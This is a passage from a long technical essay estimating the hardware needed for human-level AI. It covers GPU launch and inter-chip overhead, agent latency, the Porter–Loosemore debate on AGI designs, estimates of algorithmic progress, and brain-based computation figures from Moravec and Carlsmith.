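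The table leaves out the time a task loses refilling the caches. *fence.t.s* (2024) includes it, for a processor that wipes much of its internal state at each switch so that tasks can't spy on each other. With a switch every 10 milliseconds, the wiping slowed test programs by 1% on average, or about 100 microseconds per switch. Saving a few registers takes far less time. A task that runs for only a microsecond can't lose that much, because it never has time to fill the caches.

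### Graphics processors

Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs) as a series of short programs, each doing a matrix multiplication or a similar step. Normally the computer's main processor (CPU) has to launch each program. Most of the multiplications also need the result of the one before, so they can't run at the same time.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices. One large enough to use most of the chip's arithmetic speed takes about 100 microseconds. At that speed, a model with 200 multiplications in sequence, as the post assumes, takes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. Erdil counts four multiplications per layer in a standard model, so one with 100 layers has 400. These take 40 milliseconds at 100 microseconds each (25 tokens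 a second), or 1.8 milliseconds at 4.5 microseconds each (about 560 tokens a second).

Models can run faster than the slower figure implies. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and therefore 320 multiplications in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, these would limit it to 31 tokens a second, but the fastest service Erdil looked at ran it at about 150. When a model generates text for a few users, the multiplications are small and don't need the chip's full arithmetic speed. The 4.5-microsecond figure is closer to a true minimum, though only for that chip and the usual way of launching programs on it.

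This minimum can limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. Bandwidth limits Mistral Large 4 to 740 tokens a second, or 1.35 milliseconds per token. Only 300 multiplications of 4.5 microseconds each fit into that time. At four multiplications per layer, a model with more than 75 layers could not reach 740 tokens a second, however fast its memory was.

Measurements on newer chips also show a large gap. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 needs at least 3.93 milliseconds to read the data for one token of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, but took 14.83 milliseconds to produce it. At that rate it produces 67 tokens a second, while an estimate based on bandwidth alone would have been 254.

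Launching explains only part of such gaps. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates its share for Llama 3 8B, assuming each launch takes 5 microseconds. The share is 29.9% when the model writes one token at a time and 1.3% when it reads a new prompt. The model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so each launch starts far more work, just as each switch does with Brown's larger objects. The paper also found that the programs themselves were inefficient when writing single tokens.

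*TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) divides the time before each launch among the model's software framework, Nvidia's libraries and the launch itself. It then uses the useful-share formula again, calculating the GPU's working time as a fraction of working time plus preparation time. This fraction isn't exactly the share of time the GPU is busy, because the ordinary processor can prepare one launch while the GPU works on another.

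In the simplest way of running a model, a single thread on the ordinary processor prepares every launch, so a faster core helps but extra cores don't. In tests, a faster processor cut the total time by up to 14%. Mixtures of experts, like Mistral Large 4, needed 8 to 11 times as many launches per token as models that use all their parameters. Counting active parameters doesn't capture this extra work.

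### Messages between chips

When several chips share a model, they must combine their results after each multiplication. Erdil's simpler formula for the time this takes per token is:

waiting time = layers × 4 × 2 × hop time × (√N − 1)

N is the number of chips, and the hop time is the delay of one message between neighbouring chips, about a microsecond. The square root appears because the chips split each matrix by both rows and columns, so only about √N of them take part in each exchange. A result that travels twice round a ring of that size makes 2(√N − 1) hops.

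The following table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B on H100s, assuming two bytes per parameter and few enough users that arithmetic doesn't limit speed.

| Chips | Reading the parameters | Waiting for messages | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 236 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Speed peaks at about 26 chips, and a hundred chips are barely faster than eight. If a hop took the 15 nanoseconds that Leitl expected of the next Alpha, speed would peak at about 3,500 tokens a second with about 420 chips. But launches would then limit speed to about 700 tokens a second, because each token needs 320 multiplications and each takes 4.5 microseconds to launch. The formula is crude because real hop times depend on the network and a large group of chips would use a better arrangement than a ring.

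Engineers can include these losses in a resource check once they have measured them. The simulator in *KernelSight-LM* (2026) takes the CPU's overhead from a short test of each machine and its software, then adds only the part that doesn't overlap with the GPU's work. Given measured times for each step, it matched the real delays of vLLM to within about 2%. A design that exists only on paper can't be measured, so someone has to estimate how many launches and messages it will need.

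### Agents

An agent is a language model working in a loop with software that runs commands and other tools for it. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured how agents spent their time on 144 tasks. The model's reasoning took 40 to 45% of the time, starting up took 31 to 48%, and running tools took 13 to 24%. So doubling the model's speed would shorten the tasks by only 20 to 23%.

The paper counts both start-up and tools as operating-system overhead, which it puts at 55 to 60%. That definition is too broad, because running a program's tests is part of a programmer's work, and a person would have to wait for them too. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports tool time separately. Tools took 13 to 48% of the time in its tests, and the software that connects them to the model took up to 9%.

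*TraceLab* (2026) gives a larger figure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Over 253,391 tool calls, 18.6% of the time was spent outside the tools' own running time. Half of the calls lost at most 0.13 seconds this way. The slowest 1% lost 10 seconds or more, perhaps because a safety rule required someone to approve the command, in which case the computer didn't cause the delay.

The choice of agent framework also affects speed. *AgentLens* (2026) found that a typical call to run Python code took about 30 milliseconds in MetaGPT and 333 in LangGraph, though some of that difference may come from the code each framework ran.

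### Can engineers remove the overhead?

A defender of a slow design can reply that the overhead comes from the mapping (how the design's parts are assigned to processes and processors) and that a better mapping would remove it. This is often true. For example, a program can manage its own threads (separate sequences of instructions that share its memory) and switch between them without the kernel. *Porting and Benchmarking Chapel on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* (2026) explains that this is faster because the system's own switch also saves a record of which interruptions each thread accepts. On Linux, changing that record requires a call to the kernel, which takes longer than saving all the registers, and threads within one program don't need this step.

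On a GPU, the software can record a series of launches once and replay it for every token, or merge several steps into one program. Vellaisamy and colleagues note that recording usually requires the steps and the data sizes to stay the same. This makes recording harder for a mixture of experts, and for any other design whose next step depends on the results so far.

Some delay remains on any hardware. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one reader proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplier, which would leave nothing to launch or switch. Another calculated that a single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about 2 square kilometres, and that signals travelling at the speed of light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The first reader answered that engineers would instead use about 10,000 separate chips with optical links,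 but messages between those chips would also take time.

Designers also reduce overhead by restructuring the software. Webmind, an AI system of the late 1990s, had up to hundreds of millions of software objects, usually on computers with four processors. If 100 million objects each act once a second, each gets 40 nanoseconds of processor time, and even the Intel switch of 1.3 microseconds would take more than 30 times as long. The system therefore couldn't rely on the operating system to switch between all its objects.

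In *Webmind's Digital Environment*, Goertzel and Goertzel describe Webmind's own scheme for passing control from one node to the next. It ran on the Java virtual machine, a program that lets the same code run on any computer, and they complain that Java's facilities for switching between objects worked less well than they would have liked. Links between nodes on different computers were slower still, because using one meant sending a message.

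OpenCog, a later AGI project, ran many "MindAgents", programs that took turns working on a shared store of knowledge. On its developers' mailing list, someone suggested that an agent could keep running and let the operating system interrupt it. Cassio, another developer, replied that agents had to work in small steps, or their cycle of turns would break down. An agent could lock part of the store while it worked, but only briefly. A thought process that needed a long uninterrupted run would have to be split into pieces.

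When engineers record launches or make thread switching faster, the program still computes the same results, so an intelligent system remains intelligent. Other changes alter the results. Erdil describes one in Google's PaLM models, which run two parts of each layer side by side instead of one after the other. This can halve the number of exchanges between chips, and by his formula it would raise the top speed of a model the size of Llama 3 70B from 236 to about 360 tokens a second. But the second part no longer receives the first part's output, so someone has to train the new network and test whether it is as capable as the old one.

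Webmind's designers changed much more than the order of two steps. Ben Goertzel writes that on other hardware Webmind would have been similar at the abstract level but "different in almost every detail". He could treat the two versions as the same mind because he had a theory of which details matter. Someone without such a theory would have to build and test both.

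## How far does the verdict depend on the assumed architecture?

Porter's post about the $850,000 machine started an argument on the AGI list in June 2008. Richard Loosemore, another member, told him that the problem was understanding how to build an AGI. Porter answered that people already knew how to build much of it. He conceded that nobody had the whole architecture, but he thought there were several good approaches, including Ben Goertzel's Novamente project. He expected that within six years, less than $3 million would buy hardware on which researchers could run the parts they had solved and use them to work on the rest.

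Loosemore replied that people had said this every year since 1970, always because they believed it would work. Porter thought his record was different. In 1970, after working through a reading list from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, he had rejected Minsky's claim that the minicomputers of the day would surpass human intelligence within several years. He had concluded that a human-level AI would need to store many terabytes and access large parts of them several times a second. No AGI researcher had yet worked with such a machine, so nobody had shown his prediction wrong.

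Loosemore asked how Porter had chosen that figure. He wanted to know whether Porter had calculated how many concepts a brain holds, how many experiences a person has in a lifetime, or the rate of chunking (the grouping of several items into one remembered unit), or whether the figure was a hunch.

Those counts depend on a theory too. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day over 30 years is awake for about 630 million seconds. A mind that stores one experience every ten seconds, at a kilobyte each, needs 63 gigabytes, which Porter's $33,000 server could hold. A mind that stores one every second, at 100 kilobytes each, needs 63 terabytes, 21 times the memory of his $850,000 system. To choose between these figures, someone has to decide what counts as an experience and how much of it a mind keeps.

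Porter also pointed to programs that already worked. Serre and Poggio had a vision system that learned to recognise objects. Geoffrey Hinton had found a way to train neural networks with thousands of hidden nodes in several layers. Hecht-Nielsen had a program that could read one sentence and write a plausible next one, although nobody had taught it grammar. Loosemore was unimpressed because he saw a gulf between the first quick stage of recognising an object and the ability to learn and use abstract concepts.

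The failures since 1970 are good evidence that confidence in a partial design doesn't predict success. They are weaker evidence about hardware, because either a wrong design or too small a machine would have made a project fail. Nobody had refuted Porter's prediction, but only because nobody could test it. Of the work he listed, Hinton's is the most similar to today's language models, which are also many-layered networks that learn automatically. A careful check of Novamente's resource requirements would not have shown what hardware those models need.

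### The complex systems problem

Loosemore distrusted partial designs because of what he called the complex systems problem. In a complex system, many parts interact in such tangled, nonlinear ways that nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules the parts follow. He thought minds were probably complex systems, because every proposed AI design seemed to include such interactions once it covered how the system learns and develops.

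In his made-up example, evolution built the brain from "concept-builder" units that constantly battle one another. Most are inactive at any moment, while some produce new units or become fixated on a small cluster of others. Much of this looks orderly from outside. One unit seems to represent a chair, another the idea of being upside down, and two concepts sometimes seem to combine into a new one. An engineer would naturally build a tidier version in which each unit has a precise meaning, but it wouldn't work, because the brain's intelligence depended on the battle. Even if 99% of the original mechanism made sense and only 1% looked pointless, the engineer couldn't work out the missing 1% from what it has to achieve, because its effect doesn't indicate what the mechanism looks like.

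According to Loosemore, this leaves AI researchers with three options. They can build the tidy version and hope it works. They can build it and then search for the missing mechanisms, which might take a computer the size of a planet. Or they can keep the design close enough to the human mind that small adjustments will make it work. He wanted researchers to build and test many systems to find out which mechanisms produce intelligence.

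If he was right, Porter's plan to test partial designs could give misleading results. *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, a September 2005 post to the SL4 list, describes an AGI that works well with a few well-structured pieces of knowledge from its programmer but then gradually stops working, so its early success would not have predicted its later failure.

Loosemore presented this as a risk and said that nobody could measure it in advance. He added that the problem would explain fifty years of disappointing AI research, though machines that were too small would explain it too. On his blog he had said that four features make a system impossible to understand or design: memory, adaptation, identity (individuals within a type) and nonlinearity. Porter (2008) challenged this with the example of the internet, which has all four. Its routers store tables, adapt to traffic, have individual addresses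 and slow down sharply as they fill up, yet engineers designed it. But they also tested and corrected it for decades, which is closer to how Loosemore wanted people to work than to designing a mind on paper.

A resource check can go wrong because a missing mechanism may need far more computing than its share of the design suggests. Porter's rat-sized network has 6 × 10⁷ nodes, and updating every link once takes 6 × 10¹¹ updates. If the missing 1% of the design is a single rule that makes every node compete with every other node, one round of competition takes 3.6 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, 6,000 times as many. An engineer who had checked only the other 99% could have approved a machine thousands of times too slow. The missing rule might instead need almost no computing, but nobody can tell until they know the rule.

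### The same machine under other assumptions

Porter's estimates depend heavily on how he assumed the program would read memory. His machine would run at 1/158 of the rat's speed if the program fetched each link from an unpredictable place in memory. In *What Sort of Hardware $33K and $850K Buys Today*, he also considered Matt Mahoney's suggestion to store the links as a matrix, like the tables in Mahoney's later brain-sized network, so that each processor core can read memory in order. Porter assumed that a core could process a gigabyte of the matrix per second, at two bytes per entry. His 384 cores would then process 192 billion entries per second (he wrote 256 billion at one point, but his table gives 192 billion).

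He also mentioned, without giving a source, that some people claimed only about 1% of synapses function. If so, the program would need to update only 6 × 10⁹ synapses for each second of rat activity.

| How the program reads the links | Synapses it updates | Updates needed per second of rat activity | Updates the machine makes per second | Speed compared with the rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random access | All | 6 × 10¹¹ | 3.8 × 10⁹ | 1/158 |
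| Matrix, in order | All | 6 × 10¹¹ | 1.92 × 10¹¹ | about 1/3 |
| Random access | 1% | 6 × 10⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁹ | about 0.6 |
| Matrix, in order | 1% | 6 × 10⁹ | 1.92 × 10¹¹ | 32 |

The speed changes about 5,000-fold between the first row and the last, on exactly the same hardware.

The matrix figures are optimistic because they assume the program spends no time on empty entries. A plain table for this network would have 3.6 × 10¹⁵ entries, and only one in 6,000 would hold a synapse. The table would need 2,400 times the machine's memory. Even with enough memory, the program would take more than five hours to read the table for each second of rat activity, compared with less than three minutes using random access.

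Mahoney's cubes, which group nearby neurons into smaller tables, would raise the share of filled entries to one in ten. Reading those tables would take 31 seconds if the machine had four times its actual memory. Removing 99% of the synapses wouldn't make this faster, since the program would still read every empty entry. To run at 32 times the rat's speed, the program would have to store only the working synapses and still read them in order. Porter thought that compressing the rows and working on a few columns at a time might do this, but he expected the compressed table to take more bytes per connection. He warned that sparseness and the limits of the cache might slow the program by a factor of 10 to 100, which would leave it running at between 3 and 0.3 times the rat's speed.

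To choose the faster method, a programmer also has to know how selective the AI's reasoning will be. Porter expected an AGI to block most of the messages its nodes could send, so that it followed only promising lines of thought. If 1% of the links carry a message in a given second, a random-access program can ignore the others, while a matrix program reads them all. Random access would then be about twice as fast.

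The table also covers a reduction in memory alone. Even with 1% of the synapses, the network limits a random-access program to between a seventh and a half of the rat's speed if each firing node still sends a message to the other 23 servers.

A factor of about 50 in the 5,000-fold difference comes from reading the same links in a better order. The program makes the same updates and gets the same results, so a programmer can justify this change without knowing anything about intelligence. The remaining factor of 100 comes from leaving out most of the synapses, and justifying that requires evidence that the animal can think without them.

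### How much computing do better algorithms save?

The amount of computing that real AI systems need also depends on their architecture. When researchers find a better architecture, training method or data, they can train an equally capable model with less computing. Estimates of how much this algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the source of the 3-fold figure. It starts from a formula for how badly a model predicts text:

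L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The paper replaces N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year, so a newer model counts as larger than an older one of the same size. Its estimate of the rate of progress is the growth rate that best fits the data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and that the computing needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year (95% range 1.8 to 6.3).

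This method wrongly assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers' own techniques made up to a 61-fold difference in the computing needed to reach a given capability. In Epoch AI's review of these estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the people behind the 2024 figure acknowledges the problem and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

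Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, C, and related it to the model's training computation, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with more computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The value of k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since each family used the same training recipe throughout. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

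The result is very sensitive to k, because halving k squares the factor. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4-fold progress a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. Each family had only four models, so twelve models determine how the scores of all the others translate into computing.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the author estimated how fast the training computation needed to reach each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index of abilities fell. For each score, the author fitted a line to the models that reached it with less computation than any before them. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted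 average was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. The author removed both and got 16-fold and 44-fold a year, and the reader withdrew that point. But any single number drawn from the original results is uncertain, because the lines for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and leaving out Grok 3 lowers the steepest only to about 3,000-fold.

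| Estimate | What had to stay equal | Fall in computing per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error in predicting text | about 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on many benchmarks | about 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Score on one index, reached with the least computing so far | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest excludes improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to reason step by step, while the other two include some of them. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly other models reach an ability that one model has already shown. Catching up is easier because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output and not count the larger model's training. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew had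 been trained this way.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the apparent contribution of newer algorithms to image recognition also depends on the performance target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more computing, so newer algorithms appear to have saved little. But old methods might need almost unlimited computing to reach a hard target, which makes newer algorithms seem responsible for nearly all the improvement.

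In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained two architectures at a range of sizes: the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time, and the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. For the largest training runs of 2017, the researchers estimated that it would have needed about 77 times as much. Someone who assumed that the 7.9-fold saving from a small experiment also applied to a large model would therefore have underestimated the saving by a factor of about ten.

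Most estimates still assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every size, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress came from running a few good ideas on larger machines. But they extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷, so the trend could fail at the sizes that matter most. In Epoch AI's review, the writer's personal best guess is that algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He points out that this implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar architectures, and he suggests that better training data explains much of it.

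All of these figures are about training, while a resource check is usually about running a finished system. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an estimate for running, based on the price of using openly available models with equal scores on a set of difficult science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the price fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. At that rate, a machine 158 times too slow would become fast enough in a little over four years without new hardware.

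A model that takes less computing to train isn't always cheaper to run. MIRI compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the computing to train and did better on tests. But it costs more to use, because it generates many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token.

These rates also describe abilities that some model already has. They can show how quickly the computing needed for a human-level system might fall after someone builds one, but not how much the first one will need.

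### Does the objection reach a fully specified program?

If Porter's estimates were right, his random-access graph program would still be too slow for those servers today, even if better algorithms now exist. Showing that every AGI would be too slow requires showing that every possible mind needs about as many updates and can't arrange them any better.

The complex systems problem doesn't prevent us from checking whether the hardware can run a particular program either, if the program does a fixed amount of work. A meteorologist can count the operations in each step of a weather simulation before running it, without knowing whether it will forecast rain.

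However, the program has to be specified in more detail than the word "design" usually implies. An engineer can't tell from a list of Porter's nodes, links and strengths whether the program reads them at random or in order, and that can change its speed by a factor of up to 50. Showing that a machine can run the design takes only one arrangement that is fast enough, while showing that it can't means ruling out every arrangement that gives the same results. Porter rejected one way of running the network, and his matrix figures didn't settle whether another would work.

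Loosemore's imaginary brain poses a different difficulty, because its workload depends on its behaviour. The machine has to update only the units that are awake, so if 2% are awake on average and learning something difficult wakes 40%, it has to do 20 times as much work. Perhaps nobody can predict the increase without running the system. An engineer can allow for this by assuming that every unit is awake at once. But units can also produce new units, so the workload has no upper bound unless the designer limits their number, and a limit might damage whatever made the system intelligent.

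Apart from such cases, Loosemore's argument is about whether a design would be intelligent. In the earlier illustration, someone was 90% sure that a design would fit a machine and 10% sure that it would do a person's work. Loosemore's objections are a reason to lower the 10%, but they give little reason to change the 90%.

His own remedy also depends on resource checks. To find out by experiment which designs are intelligent, researchers have to run them long enough to see what they learn. At 1/158 of the rat's speed, a year of experience would take 158 years, while at 32 times its speed it would take 11 days. Researchers with many candidate designs and one machine therefore have to know which designs the machine can run fast enough to test.

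## Does the human brain give a figure that needs no theory?

Porter and Mahoney both based their figures on brains, which certainly think, whereas a new design may not. The same fact supports a more general argument. Whatever intelligence is, the human brain has it. A machine that can reproduce what the brain does when a person thinks can therefore run a human-level AI, and nobody has to know why it works. If this argument from existence succeeds, it establishes claim B and gives an upper bound on the hardware needed. It has four premises:

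1. The brain does a person's intellectual work, given senses to inform it and muscles to carry out its decisions.
2. A computer can calculate the brain activity that this work depends on.
3. Someone can say which activity that is.
4. Someone can count the operations, memory and messages needed to calculate it at the brain's own speed.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, assumes that ordinary computers can do the brain's calculation. He notes that scientists widely share this view, although some people, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, reject it. Most disagreement about brain-based figures is over which brain activity matters, because that determines what to count.

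### Turing's storage and Moravec's retina

Alan Turing made one of the earliest estimates in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper describes the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing guessed that a machine could play it well with 10⁹ bits of storage (125 megabytes), at least if the judge were blind. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that most of the storage held visual impressions and very little served higher thinking, so his guess relied on a view of what the brain's storage is for.

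He didn't expect speed to be a problem, because the electronic parts of his day worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That compares one part with one cell and leaves out the billions of cells working at the same time.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing speed from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he wrote that the retina detects edges and movements in a million patches of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions a second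 for the whole brain.

The multiplication assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing as the retina does, and the result depends on how one measures the tissue. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. But his 1998 article gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would make the answer 10¹². His volume figure is also doubtful, because he gave the retina an area of less than one square centimetre, while anatomists usually put it at about 11. With the larger area and the thickness he gave, the brain is only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 3 × 10¹².

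The estimate also depends on what one takes the retina's job to be. Moravec's figures allow 1,000 instructions a second for each of the million cells that send signals down the optic nerve. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict when such cells will fire, and Carlsmith reports that these networks use at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. Scaling that up as Moravec did gives 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates little weight, partly because nobody knows how much of the networks' computing is necessary.

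Moravec's estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's neurons, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. He instead had in mind very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. To write them, someone would have to know what each group achieves. People broadly knew this for the retina, but they still don't for most of the brain.

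To check his figure for the brain, Moravec compared it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated Deep Blue as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure, and found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and chess programs have since come to need far less computation. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes a 2018 remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat people at chess. By Moravec's reasoning, each more efficient chess program would lower the estimate for Kasparov's brain, even though his brain hasn't changed.

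### Counting synapses

Carlsmith, a philosopher working for the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he trusted most adds up the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to the synapses where it meets other neurons. The computing needed to model what happens there is:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse

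Carlsmith took the brain to have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. Earlier estimates often used 100 spikes a second per synapse, but the brain doesn't have the energy for that. According to one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

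In the simplest model, each spike that arrives at a synapse adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. Carlsmith's high estimate of 100 operations per spike leaves room for complications, such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over milliseconds, for which one researcher allowed 40 operations. The total for the whole brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

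A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. This can take a lot of computation even though brains have far fewer neurons than synapses, because the simulation may have to repeat the calculation a thousand times a second or more. The amount of computation depends almost entirely on the model of the neuron.

| How the simulation decides when a neuron fires | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|
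| One simple operation every 10 milliseconds, as in artificial neural networks | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, two short equations | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane | 10¹⁷ |
| A deep neural network trained to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron | 10²¹ |
| That detailed model itself | perhaps 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith found no consensus about which model is good enough. Several of the experts expected a model simpler than Hodgkin-Huxley to be enough, while others were unsure or leaned towards higher figures.

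Another method estimates an upper limit from the brain's energy use. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, from which Anders Sandberg calculated that it can erase at most 1.6 × 10²² bits a second. He used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, but the usual formula gives 3 × 10⁻²¹ at body temperature, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10²¹. This method requires almost no knowledge of neurons. It would fail if the brain did much of its computation without erasing bits, or if a chip needed many operations to match what the brain does by erasing one bit, but Carlsmith thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the limit.

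The other two methods are Moravec's, which scales up from one part of the brain, and one based on communication. To apply the second, the research group AI Impacts estimated how fast signals travel through the brain's network, assumed that the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as some existing computers, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith discussed such estimates only briefly and hadn't vetted them.

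Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that a machine needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He compared his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to bridge that river, but a better engineer might use far fewer, so his figures can't support claim C.

One H100 supplies almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But Carlsmith assumed that the machine has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and warned readers not to judge particular computers by his figures. At one byte per synapse, storing even 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes, which would require 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every step. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues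 (2025) conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does.

### How much of the brain has to be simulated?

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. By Carlsmith's account, their estimates run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. A network of spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸, and a simulation that includes the cells' metabolism takes 10²⁵. These figures are rough, and Carlsmith notes that the 10¹⁸ doesn't seem to fit their method, which would multiply 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 operations and 1,000 steps a second to give 10¹⁹.

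It would take about a thousand H100s at full speed to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ten billion to reach 10²⁵, and 10²⁸ to reach 10⁴³. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants mostly expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism. Carlsmith points out that people who attend such a workshop aren't a representative sample.

The highest figure, 10⁴³ FLOP/s, relies on the least theory. It is for a simulation of every molecule in the brain, and assumes only that chemistry is correct and that nothing smaller matters. But it is useless as a bound, because no foreseeable machine comes near it. Getting a useful figure requires leaving out details and giving a reason to think that the brain would think just as well without them.

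Eve Marder, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, explained why such reasons are hard to find. To know which details of a circuit matter, researchers have to know what the circuit does, which nobody knows for most of the brain. Matching a neuron's recorded activity isn't enough. Carlsmith compares it to predicting the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of human conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Better recordings might not solve the problem. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a 1970s microprocessor in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns but couldn't work out how the chip processes information.

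Some experts argued that neurons must do something simple because so little information goes in and out of them. Carlsmith wasn't convinced, because a short input can require a lot of computation. Factoring one number of about 800 bits, for example, took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core.

Researchers can instead find out by building a simplified copy of an animal's nervous system, comparing its behaviour with the animal's, and restoring details until the two match. Leitl's plan to upload a nematode was an experiment of this kind. *C. elegans*, the usual laboratory worm, has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At the Hodgkin-Huxley rate, simulating all of them takes about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which a phone can supply. Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson of the OpenWorm project told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's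 nervous system does. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models with simulated bodies reproduced specific behaviours of the worm.

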